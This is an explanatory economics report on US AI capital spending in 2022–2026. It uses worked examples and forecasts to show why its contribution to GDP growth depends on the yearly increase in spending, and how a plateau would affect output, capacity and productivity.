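# Why GDP growth depends on growth in investment, and what a peak in AI capital spending would do to output and earnings

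## AI capital spending and how GDP growth is measured

AI capital spending (capex) is what companies spend on long-lived assets for artificial intelligence: chips, servers, networking gear, data centre buildings and power equipment. In the United States, it is now large enough to affect gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services produced in the country in a given period. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, up from the government's first estimate of 3.4%, partly because of the AI buildout, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

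GDP growth is the change in output from one period to the next, so capital spending adds to growth only when it rises. Suppose companies spend $400 billion in one year and $750 billion in each of the next two, with prices unchanged and everything made domestically. In the second year, the $350 billion increase adds to growth. In the third year, spending is still at its record level but contributes nothing to growth. A fall to $700 billion would subtract from growth, even though that is far more than the companies spent in the first year.

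### What the money buys and who spends it

Most AI capital spending goes on computing equipment. At Alphabet, Google's parent, servers and networking gear made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and they generally have a useful life of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that about three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital spending that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Many of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run thousands of calculations side by side. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that one modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including land, building, electrical systems and liquid cooling.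 The rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that.

Several companies help produce such a rack. Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom designs the chips. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea manufacture most of them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply memory. Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro assemble the parts, often in Asia or Mexico, and data centre owners buy the finished racks. The largest owners, called hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Meta mostly uses its machines for its own apps, while the other four rent out computing capacity. Their customers include AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models on rented machines and sell access to those models. Some firms have several of these roles. Alphabet, for example, has its own AI chips, data centres and AI lab.

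AI capex usually refers to only one of the payments along this chain, the purchase by the data centre owner. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033. This spending is an operating cost for Anthropic and revenue for Microsoft, and it helps pay for servers that Microsoft records as capex. Adding up the spending at every step would therefore count the same servers several times.

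Ownership is so concentrated that the filings of a few companies cover most of the sector. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Among smaller owners, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) counts about $38 billion of capex in 2025 at Elon Musk's xAI and four specialised firms that rent out AI computing, the best known of which is CoreWeave.

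### The record from 2022 to 2026

Wachter and Wachter took their figures from company filings and, for 2026, mostly from management forecasts. The fund manager Vanguard publishes a second series, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which uses market analysts' average forecast for periods companies have not yet reported.

| Year | Wachter and Wachter, five firms ($bn) | Share of US GDP | Vanguard ($bn) | Yearly increase, Vanguard ($bn) | Growth rate, Vanguard |
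|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 159 | +28 | +21% |
| 2023 | 150 | n/a | 154 | −5 | −3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 241 | +87 | +56% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 416 | +175 | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 777 | +361 | +87% |

Both series are flat in 2023 and then climb steeply. For comparison, total US business investment in office buildings, factories, machines and software was running at $4.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). That was the latest figure available in early February 2026.

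The shares of GDP are rough because they compare worldwide spending with American output. The 98% growth that the Wachter series implies for 2026 also needs correcting. Its 2025 figure for Microsoft, $65 billion, covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, while its 2026 figure, $175 billion, is based on analysts' reading of later spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an earlier post on Fitzgerald's blog, puts Microsoft's spending in calendar 2025 at $118 billion, including finance leases. Using that figure lowers the five-firm growth rate for 2026 from 98% to about 74%. That is still faster than the 66% rise in 2025 that Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* found for the four largest spenders.

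### Why totals for 2026 differ

Published totals for AI capital spending in 2026 range from about $650 billion to $1 trillion, partly because they were compiled at different times. In January, the combined guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was a little over $640 billion. By October it was $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's tally. Oracle, which many counts leave out, adds about $65 billion. October guidance plus Oracle comes to roughly $795 billion, close to the $794 billion analyst consensus in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

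Companies also differ in whether their capex includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* therefore recalculated the numbers from filings, adding new finance leases to cash purchases for all five firms. On that measure, they spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, compared with the $381 billion in the table.

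Mixing definitions of capital spending can make it appear to level off when it is still rising. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the four firms in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting that from their full-year guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. This understates the fourth quarter because the count includes Amazon's finance leases, while Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. Alphabet's guidance implies an increase from $51 billion in the third quarter to at least $63 billion in the fourth, and Microsoft expects an increase from $45 billion to more than $50 billion.

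Other arrangements keep spending out of the totals. Meta has taken a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), warns that headline capex could increasingly understate how much is being built as hyperscalers lease more of their capacity. Amazon's total, by contrast, overstates its AI spending because it includes warehouses and delivery trucks. Its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter.

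Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion figure covers AI investment by all companies worldwide. Its economists added spending by other listed firms, private firms and foreign firms, left out finance leases where they could, and subtracted what the US hyperscalers had spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then used the locations of announced projects to estimate that $581 billion of the spending, or 1.8% of US GDP, takes place in the United States. This estimate is a better starting point for questions about US growth than the 2.4% in the table, though Goldman concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify.

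### How GDP growth is measured

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports). Investment here means newly produced equipment, buildings (including housing), software and research, plus changes in inventories. Buying shares does not count. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad, including many of the servers in American data centres.

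Nominal GDP growth includes price rises, and real GDP growth excludes them. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal GDP grew 6.2% and real GDP 4.3%, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. "Growth" on its own normally means real growth.

Both numbers are annual rates, meaning the growth over a full year if the quarter's pace held for four quarters. For the third quarter of 2025, the BEA (2026) gave real growth as 4.4% at an annual rate and 1.1% at a quarterly rate. Companies do not annualise their growth figures, so these can't be compared directly with the national ones. The four largest spenders raised capex by 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 120% at an annual rate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026)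 reports that national investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first official estimate, or about 8% in the quarter.

Percentage points can also be confused with percentages. When the BEA revised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, it raised the figure by 0.9 percentage points, or 26%. Economists state each component's contribution to growth in percentage points. If investment in computers contributes one point to growth of 4%, it accounts for a quarter of the growth. Readers cannot tell from the contribution alone how fast that investment itself grew.

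Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter, and the estimates change long afterwards. The annual rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.2% in the fourth, and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In January 2026, Carpinelli and her co-authors used a figure of −0.6% for the first quarter of 2025; by November the official figure was 0.1%. A claim that AI produced a large share of one quarter's growth can therefore become outdated even if AI spending doesn't change.

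### Company capex and investment in the national accounts

The capex a company reports differs from the investment counted in GDP, even for the same data centre. Hyperscalers report worldwide totals, while US GDP counts only investment in the United States. Microsoft said only that more than half of its planned $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would be spent there. Capex also includes land, which GDP excludes because nobody produced it. Microsoft's recent spending also reflects higher memory and storage prices. Paying more for the same equipment raises capex but, if statisticians measure prices well, leaves real investment unchanged.

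Some AI spending counts as investment in GDP even though no company records it as capital spending. When OpenAI rents computers from Amazon to train a model, it buys no long-lived equipment, but the national accounts can treat the cost as research and development, which is a form of investment. Statisticians may also leave some GPU servers out of investment by misclassifying them as ordinary business inputs, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out.

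The national accounts also have no line for AI. As Soto and colleagues explain, researchers have to estimate AI investment from broader categories such as computers, software, data centre construction and power facilities, and the computer category includes ordinary office machines. So dividing the yearly increase in company capex by GDP does not give AI's contribution to GDP growth.

### Three kinds of peak

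"AI spending has peaked" can mean that its growth rate, its yearly increase or its level has stopped rising. The three peaks can happen years apart, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Year | Level ($bn) | Yearly increase ($bn) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | | |
| 2 | 400 | +200 | 100% |
| 3 | 700 | +300 | 75% |
| 4 | 900 | +200 | 29% |
| 5 | 1,000 | +100 | 11% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

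The growth rate of spending peaks in year 2, the yearly increase in year 3 and the level in year 5. GDP growth depends on the yearly increase, at least while GDP changes slowly. In year 3 the growth rate of spending is already falling, but spending contributes more to GDP growth than in any other year of the boom. In year 4 spending sets a record, but its contribution shrinks. Spending levels off only in year 6, when the contribution reaches zero, and most of the fall in the contribution has happened by then.

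Yearly figures show that actual AI spending had not peaked by 2026 in level, yearly increase or growth rate. In Vanguard's series, the yearly increase and the growth rate have both risen every year since 2023. Analysts' forecasts in that series put spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027. That rounded figure implies an increase of around $320 billion, down from $361 billion in 2026. Spending would still grow by more than 40%, but its direct contribution to GDP growth would probably be smaller than in 2026.

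## Why GDP growth depends on the change in investment

AI spending has to rise to add to GDP growth, because GDP counts each period's output separately. A data centre finished last year adds nothing to this year's investment, so companies have to spend the same amount again to keep output from falling.

### The contribution formula

For this purpose, GDP can be divided into AI spending on American production and everything else. The first part equals total AI spending times its domestic share, the fraction that goes to producers in the United States.

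GDP = domestic share × AI spending + everything else

Now subtract the same line for the previous year. If the domestic share has stayed the same, GDP has risen by the domestic share times the yearly increase in AI spending, plus the increase in everything else. Dividing by last year's GDP turns those dollars into percentage points of growth, and the AI part is its contribution:

contribution = domestic share × yearly increase ÷ last year's GDP

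Investment's contribution to GDP growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion adds as much to growth as one from $1,100 billion to $1,200 billion.

Statistical offices often write the formula differently. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP*, multiplies a component's share of last year's GDP by the component's growth rate. The result is the same because last year's spending on the component is the numerator of the share and the denominator of the growth rate, so it cancels. This version shows why a growth rate is hard to interpret alone. A component that grows 50% contributes as much to GDP growth as a component half as large that grows 100%.

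The official US calculation is more complicated because prices also change. BEA's *Estimating Methods* takes the change in the quantity of each component and values it at a mix of this year's and last year's prices, after removing general inflation from this year's. If companies buy the same quantity of servers in both years, the contribution is zero, regardless of how many they buy or how the price changes. BEA also warns against the common shortcut of subtracting one year's inflation-adjusted dollars from the next year's and dividing by GDP. Those dollar figures exaggerate the importance of computers, whose output has grown fast while their prices fell sharply.

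Consumer spending contributed 2.2 points to GDP growth of 3.6% in the fourth quarter of 2003. As BEA explains, GDP would have grown 1.4% if consumer spending had stayed flat. This arithmetic holds everything else constant, but in a real economy a change in consumer spending would have altered other components as well.

The formula also assumes a fixed domestic share. If spending stayed at $1,400 billion but the domestic share rose from 35% to 40%, say because American factories took over some chip production, US output would rise by $70 billion. That would add 0.23 percentage points to growth in a $31 trillion economy.

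### A worked path

The table applies the formula to a made-up path for AI spending. It holds GDP at $31 trillion and assumes a domestic share of 35%. The last column gives the American production that the spending pays for, as a percentage of GDP.

| Year | AI spending ($bn) | Growth rate | Yearly increase ($bn) | Contribution to GDP growth (points) | Production paid for (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
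| 1 | 400 | | | | 0.45 |
| 2 | 800 | 100% | +400 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 50% | +400 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 17% | +200 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 1,260 | −10% | −140 | −0.16 | 1.42 |

The first three figures are close to what the five hyperscalers spent in 2025 and to forecasts for 2026 and 2027. For 2027, Goldman Sachs strategists expect $1.2 trillion and the consensus is $1.1 trillion, according to *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The year 4 figure uses a growth rate from another forecast. In August, Goldman Sachs projected that US AI investment would rise from 2.5% of GDP in 2027 to 2.8% in 2028, which implies growth of about 17% once GDP growth is included. The flat fifth year and the fall in the sixth are hypothetical.

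Between years 2 and 3, the growth rate of spending halves from 100% to 50%, but the contribution to GDP growth stays at 0.45 points because companies again increase spending by $400 billion. The contribution doesn't reach zero until year 5, two years after the growth rate halves.

Suppose everything else adds two percentage points to GDP growth each year. GDP then grows 2.45% in years 2 and 3, 2.23% in year 4, 2% in year 5 and 1.84% in year 6. GDP growth speeds up or slows down depending on how the yearly increase in spending changes. That increase shrinks by $200 billion in year 4 and by another $200 billion in year 5, and each time GDP growth falls by 0.23 points. When spending itself falls in year 6, GDP growth drops by only another 0.16 points. If spending then stays at $1,260 billion in year 7, GDP growth recovers to 2%, even though spending is still 10% below its peak.

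To keep adding 0.45 points to GDP growth, spending would have to rise by $400 billion every year, to $1,600 billion in year 4, $2,000 billion in year 5, and so on. The $400 billion would also have to grow with GDP, because the contribution is measured relative to GDP. Spending that only keeps pace with the economy adds very little to growth. In year 5, spending pays for production worth 1.58% of GDP, and if that production grew 2% a year in real terms, it would contribute 0.03 points.

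The example is crude because it compares worldwide spending in current dollars with US GDP. Its 35% domestic share therefore has to exclude both the data centres that American companies build abroad and the imported equipment in those they build at home. That share is probably too high. Goldman's August estimates put about 58% of worldwide AI investment in the United States, and Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that imports make up 75% of the recent rise in American data centre spending. Together, these figures imply a domestic share of about 15%, which would lower the contribution from 0.45 points to 0.19. Price rises would reduce the real contribution further. With these adjustments, the contribution still holds steady in year 3, halves in year 4 and disappears in year 5.

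A plateau can also take time to show up in annual figures. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta kept spending at their pace of the third quarter of 2026, a little over $210 billion a quarter, their spending would add nothing to growth in any later quarter. But they would spend about $840 billion in 2027, at least $100 billion more than their guidance for 2026, so the annual accounts would show a positive contribution to growth even though spending did not rise during the year.

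### When the contribution might peak

Published forecasts show the same sequence as the worked path. The fund manager AllianceBernstein puts the peak in capital spending growth at the five hyperscalers at 85% in 2024, with growth slipping to 76% in 2026. (Vanguard's figures show the growth rate still rising in 2026.) AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) nevertheless shows AI-related investment adding more to GDP growth over those two years, reaching about 1.4 points in 2026 and 2027. That contribution then falls to about 0.6 points by 2030, while hyperscaler spending doubles to nearly $1.6 trillion. The firm advises investors to watch the growth rate of spending, and says the contribution will fall as that rate falls. By its own numbers, this rule would have given a false alarm in 2025. The 1.4 points also cover all business investment in computers, related equipment and software, with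 no deduction for imports.

In a baseline that Goldman Sachs published in April 2026, worldwide AI capital spending rises every year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1,636 billion in 2031, but most of the yearly increases are smaller than the one before. The increase is $246 billion in 2027 and $57 billion in 2031. With the same 35% share and $31 trillion economy as in the table, the contribution to GDP growth falls from 0.28 percentage points in 2027 to 0.06 in 2031.

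This explains how Goldman can say AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak while forecasting a surge in spending. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the first view in October. A few weeks later, Goldman projected that global AI investment would rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027. It expected the year-over-year change, as a share of GDP, to be largest in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). After that, spending can keep rising while its support for growth weakens.

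Forecasters disagree about the date, though. In Vanguard's series, the consensus is that hyperscaler spending will plateau at about $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Goldman, in a note of 3 December 2026, forecasts no plateau before 2029. A Chinese report on the note, 东方财富网, *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026), gives its figures for global spending on AI infrastructure as $861 billion in 2026, $1.34 trillion in 2027 and $2.01 trillion in 2028. On that path, the growth rate falls from 56% in 2027 to 50% in 2028, but the yearly increase rises from $479 billion to $670 billion, so the contribution to GDP growth would be larger in 2028.

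Much of that 2028 figure depends on projects that builders have not started. Goldman expects companies to install 35 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2027 and 57 gigawatts in 2028 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but it regards only about 35 of the 57 as relatively low-risk. If companies completed only those, they would install as much in 2028 as in 2027. At an unchanged cost per gigawatt, spending would be flat and would add nothing to GDP growth. The record contribution forecast for 2028 therefore depends on about 22 gigawatts of less certain projects.

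### The spending of those who earn the money

The formula covers only the first round of spending. An electrician who earns more from wiring a data centre spends part of the extra income, and the shops and restaurants that receive it pay their own staff and suppliers. The multiplier is the total effect on GDP divided by the initial domestic spending. If everyone spends a third of each extra dollar on American goods and services, an initial dollar leads to 33 cents more, then 11 cents, then 4, and the total approaches $1.50, which makes the multiplier 1.5.

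If people spend their extra income at once, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the contribution in the worked path from 0.45 to 0.68 points in years 2 and 3, and from 0.23 to 0.34 in year 4. Year 5 stays at zero, and the loss in year 6 deepens from 0.16 to 0.24. If the additional rounds of spending arrive a year late, the contributions from year 2 to year 6 are 0.45, 0.68, 0.45, 0.11 and −0.16 points. The contribution then peaks in year 3 and is still slightly positive in year 5, the first year of the plateau, because of spending carried over from year 4. The fall in year 6 also reduces growth in year 7.

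The multiplier on AI spending may be lower than 1.5, partly because of interest rates. Furman simulated the data centre boom in FRB/US, a large model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and about one point of that was imported equipment. The remaining 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, so the net multiplier was close to one. In the model, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. The simulation starts from an economy already at full employment, by the Fed's estimate, with inflation above target. If many people were out of work and inflation were low, the Fed would have less reason to raise rates and the multiplier would probably be higher.

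The type of spending also matters. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn treats AI investment and AI imports as two separate changes, each with its own multiplier. In the accounts for the third quarter of 2026, the two roughly cancelled out. He suspects that the import multiplier is small because few American producers make substitutes for the imported chips and computers, so few lose sales to them. The investment multiplier may also be small, except for the construction of data centres and power stations. If he is right, a pause in server purchases would hurt the rest of the economy less than an equally large pause in construction.

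### The credit impulse

Economists have applied the same reasoning to borrowing. After the 2008 financial crisis, many forecasters expected a weak recovery because households and companies were paying down debt. Michael Biggs, then an economist at Deutsche Bank, thought they were mistakenly comparing a stock with a flow. Total debt is a stock, built up over many years, while GDP is a flow. If people borrow to spend, this year's spending depends on this year's new borrowing, and growth in spending depends on the change in new borrowing. Biggs called that change, measured relative to GDP, the credit impulse.

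In a VoxEU column, Biggs, Thomas Mayer and Andreas Pick set out the simplest case. Suppose companies fund all their investment by borrowing, borrow for nothing else and repay nothing during the year. Investment then equals the increase in debt, and the change in investment equals the change in that increase, or the second derivative of debt.

Spending can therefore recover while debt is still shrinking, as long as debt shrinks more slowly than before. If borrowers reduce their debts by $600 billion one year and by $400 billion the next, they have $200 billion more to spend in the second year. Something like this happened in the United States in the 1930s. Credit shrank by 6.7% in 1933, 2.1% in 1934 and 0.4% in 1935, while private demand, adjusted for inflation, grew 9.3% in 1934 and 10.1% in 1935. Similarly, in year 7 of the worked path, GDP growth picks up once AI spending stops falling,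 well before that spending returns to its peak.

The idea met objections when Chinn presented it in Econbrowser's *Credit Stock Growth versus New Credit* (2009). Deutsche Bank was forecasting only that the impulse would rise back to zero, and some readers took this to mean that the decline would end without any growth. Chinn answered that the bank's chart used different scales for the impulse and for demand growth, so a zero impulse corresponded to positive growth, and Biggs agreed. Similarly, GDP can grow at a healthy rate from other sources even when AI spending contributes nothing to growth. One of the readers also doubted that relationships from the decades after 1945 would hold for households so deep in debt. Biggs answered that the pattern went back to 1928, but conceded that the debt before the Great Depression had been mostly corporate.

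AI's contribution to growth follows from the definition of GDP, whereas the credit impulse depends on a historical correlation. Causation could run the other way if companies borrow more because they already plan to spend more. Borrowing is also a poor guide to the AI boom so far because, as AllianceBernstein notes, the hyperscalers have paid for most of it from their own cash. The comparison would fit better if they relied more on debt. If a company borrowed $100 billion every year to keep its data centre spending flat, its debt would rise steadily but its credit impulse would be zero.

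### Does the level matter?

People often summarize this argument as "growth matters, the level does not." For GDP growth, that is correct if "growth" means the yearly increase in real domestic spending, not the percentage growth rate of company capex. In year 3 of the worked path, the percentage growth rate halves but GDP growth doesn't change.

The slogan is wrong about output and jobs. In year 5 AI spending contributes nothing to growth, but it still pays for $490 billion of American production and the jobs of the people who do that work. In Furman's simulation, if data centre spending holds at 1.6% of GDP above trend, its likely level at the end of 2026, GDP at the end of 2028 is about 0.45% higher than it would have been without the boom, and unemployment is about a quarter of a point lower. Those effects level off and then persist. If spending instead keeps climbing by half a percent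 of GDP each year, the gain in GDP reaches about 0.7% and the reduction in unemployment about 0.35 points. Steady spending also keeps adding to the economy's productive capacity, since each year's spending buys more machines.

The level of investment also matters because it determines how much a fall in investment can subtract from GDP growth. In the worked example, a 10% cut from $400 billion would take 0.05 percentage points off growth. The same percentage cut from $1,400 billion would take off 0.16 points, and a fall from $1,400 billion back to $400 billion would take off 1.13 points.

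Other spending can keep GDP growth from slowing when AI's contribution disappears. In the worked example, other spending grows by $620 billion a year and would have to grow by $760 billion in year 5 to keep GDP growth at 2.45%. But if households and companies raise their other spending by the extra $140 billion once and then keep it there, they make up for AI in that year only. The next year, they would have to add another $140 billion beyond the usual increase.

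Other investment could partly replace growth in AI spending. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Construction of business premises, excluding data centres and power, fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs. Part of that investment might return if weaker AI demand lowered interest rates, through Federal Reserve policy or otherwise. But even a full return to 16.8% would add at most 0.7 points to growth in total, about as much as AI spending contributes in a year and a half at the pace of years 2 and 3. It is also unclear how much of the decline the AI boom caused, and so how much would reverse when the boom levelled off.

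## How the stock of data centres affects output and further investment

A data centre counts in the contribution formula only while companies are paying to build and equip it. Once it opens, it produces computing for years, and sales of that computing can also add to GDP. Installed capacity affects how much more companies need to buy.

### Two effects of investment

Domar (1946), in *Capital Expansion, Rate of Growth, and Employment*, studied how fast an economy has to grow to keep its workers and machines busy. In his analysis, an increase in investment raises demand through the multiplier, while the level of investment raises capacity, because new machines add to what the economy can produce even if companies buy no more of them than last year.

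Suppose each dollar of new capital lets the economy produce 25 cents more a year, and people save 20 cents of each dollar they earn. Net investment of $100 billion then raises capacity by $25 billion. Demand has to rise by the same amount, or some of the new machines will stand idle. The multiplier is five in this simple economy, which has no taxes, imports or interest rates to weaken it, so investment has to rise by $5 billion, or 5%. HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, derives the general rule that the required growth rate is the saving rate times the output that each dollar of capital makes possible.

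If investment stays at $100 billion instead, capacity still grows by $25 billion but demand doesn't grow. Companies with idle machines cut their investment plans, which lowers demand and leaves more machines idle.

A plateau in AI capital spending need not end that way, because most demand for AI services comes from outside data-centre construction. Households, companies and governments can keep buying more AI services while capital spending is flat. But they would have to buy quite a lot more, because capacity keeps growing for years after spending levels off.

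### Capacity during a plateau

In the table, the capital stock starts at 300 and spending stays at 140 a year. Each year, 20% of the opening stock wears out or becomes obsolete.

| Year | Opening stock | Wear | Spending | Closing stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 140 | 380 | 27% |
| 2 | 380 | 76 | 140 | 444 | 17% |
| 3 | 444 | 89 | 140 | 495 | 12% |
| 4 | 495 | 99 | 140 | 536 | 8% |

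Spending adds nothing to GDP growth after the first year, yet the stock grows by more than three quarters in four years. The increase gets smaller each year because a larger stock needs more replacement. At a stock of 700, annual wear would equal the 140 spent each year, so all spending would go on replacement. The stock approaches that level but never reaches it.

The stock of data centres can grow while spending falls. If companies cut spending from 140 to 100 in year 3, the cut would subtract from GDP growth, but the stock would still rise from 444 to 455.

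The real stock of AI equipment is in the early, fast-growing part of this path. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the stock wears out each year, and put the five hyperscalers' stock before the boom at $620 billion. Adding their spending figures year by year gives a stock of about $900 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027. If spending then stayed at their 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion, close to the plateau in Vanguard's consensus series, the stock would grow another 25% in 2028 and 15% in 2029. Keeping the stock at $2.2 trillion would take only about $540 billion a year, half of what the companies would be spending.

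These figures are in dollars, and computing capacity may grow faster. Soto and colleagues show that the cost of a given amount of computing on leading GPUs has fallen steeply, although memory has become a bottleneck. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, flat spending of 140 would raise capacity from 300 to 380, 486, 625 and 808 over four years, and capacity would have no ceiling.

### AI services as a source of GDP

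Carpinelli and colleagues argue that selling computing from data centres could soon add roughly as much to GDP as building them. They base this on the costs and rental income of one $4.5 million rack of 72 GPUs. In October 2025, Amazon and CoreWeave listed comparable racks for rent at about $6.6 million a year, and Oracle at $10.1 million. Running one costs about $190,000 a year, more than half of it for electricity.

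At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself in five to eight months. The economists round this up to about a year to allow for idle time, broken chips, overheads and discounts on long contracts. If a year's rent at least matches the original investment, and most of the computing goes to final users, a year's investment in data centres leads to a similar amount of output each year once the machines are running.

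Each of those conditions is open to doubt, starting with full use and stable prices. If customers rented the cheaper racks only half the time, payback would take about 17 months. If rents also halved, it would take about three years. Both declines are plausible over a rack's life, since the list prices date from a period of shortage and newer chips will compete with older ones. The owner could still make a profit, because servers usually last four to six years. But yearly revenue would drop from $1.47 to 37 cents per dollar invested, and the boost to GDP would shrink with it.

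The list-price figure also looks too high as an average when compared with actual cloud revenue. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $340 billion on capex in 2025. At $1.47 per dollar, that spending alone would bring in $500 billion a year. Carpinelli and colleagues put the three companies' cloud revenue from all their equipment, old and new, at about $350 billion over four quarters. The comparison is rough because some of the new equipment was not yet running, and some of the spending went on Amazon's warehouses or on machines for the companies' own products.

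The condition about final users matters most for GDP. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre counts as an export. A bank's purchase of the same service counts as an intermediate input, like its electricity. Suppose the bank pays $1 million for AI services and sells its customers the same services as before at the same prices. The cloud company has produced $1 million more, but the bank's contribution to GDP has fallen by $1 million, so GDP hasn't changed. GDP rises only if the bank produces more, or if the people and money it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

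Nobody has good data on how sales divide between final users and other firms. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users take a large share because other firms are still at an early stage of adopting AI. But they also say that corporations are the typical customers for access to AI models through software interfaces. As those customers adopt AI, a larger share of the revenue will come from intermediate sales, which do not count directly towards GDP.

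Some of the final demand, such as the computing that AI labs rent to train models, can count as investment. This spending adds to growth only if the labs spend more on training than the year before.

The evidence from the national accounts is mixed. American exports of computer services, which include cloud services, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11%. The increase of about $8 billion equals 0.03% of GDP. In the accounts that measure GDP by industry, the technology sectors added about 0.5 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the second. More than half of the 0.7 points came from computer systems design and related services, a category that also covers IT work unrelated to AI.

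If AI capital spending stops growing, sales of AI services can still rise as the stock of data centres grows, which could reduce the drag on GDP growth. In the scenario above, the hyperscalers' stock rises by about $550 billion in 2028 while spending is flat. Suppose 58% of the new equipment is in the United States, the share Goldman Sachs estimated for AI investment. If each extra dollar of equipment earned $1.47 a year from final users, US GDP would gain about 1.5%. If it earned 30 cents, the gain would be about 0.3%.

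The lower figure is closer to recent experience. In 2025 the three clouds' revenue was growing by at least $60 billion a year, while the five hyperscalers' stock of data centres grew by about $200 billion. That is roughly 30 cents of added revenue per dollar of added stock, and the revenue includes conventional cloud services and sales to other businesses. This support for growth would fade during a plateau in capital spending, because the stock would grow by less each year.

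### The effect on productivity

Computing sold to businesses adds to GDP mainly by making them more productive. Experiments have consistently found that AI tools speed up particular tasks, but as of July 2026 Soto and colleagues saw no clear sign of a productivity gain from AI in the economy as a whole. They sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time, so AI may not be the reason for the difference.

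Several things could explain the gap between experiments and national statistics. A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for someone to review it, so the company's output rises by less than the programmer's. Many firms that report using AI use it only lightly. Past technologies with many uses also took years to raise measured productivity. The statistics may also miss some gains, particularly in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to do the same work more cheaply and cuts its fees, its measured output may fall.

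Economists' forecasts of the eventual gain vary widely. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years, based on the tasks it could affect. That estimate may be too low because it reflects what AI models could do in 2024, and they have improved greatly since then. According to the evaluation group METR, the length of software tasks they can complete has been doubling every several months.

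Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify the spending. In their model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to productivity in the AI sector, so if productivity doubles, companies want twice as much capital. They can therefore work out the productivity gain needed to justify the investment by looking at the spending required to reach the new level of capital and then to replace what wears out.

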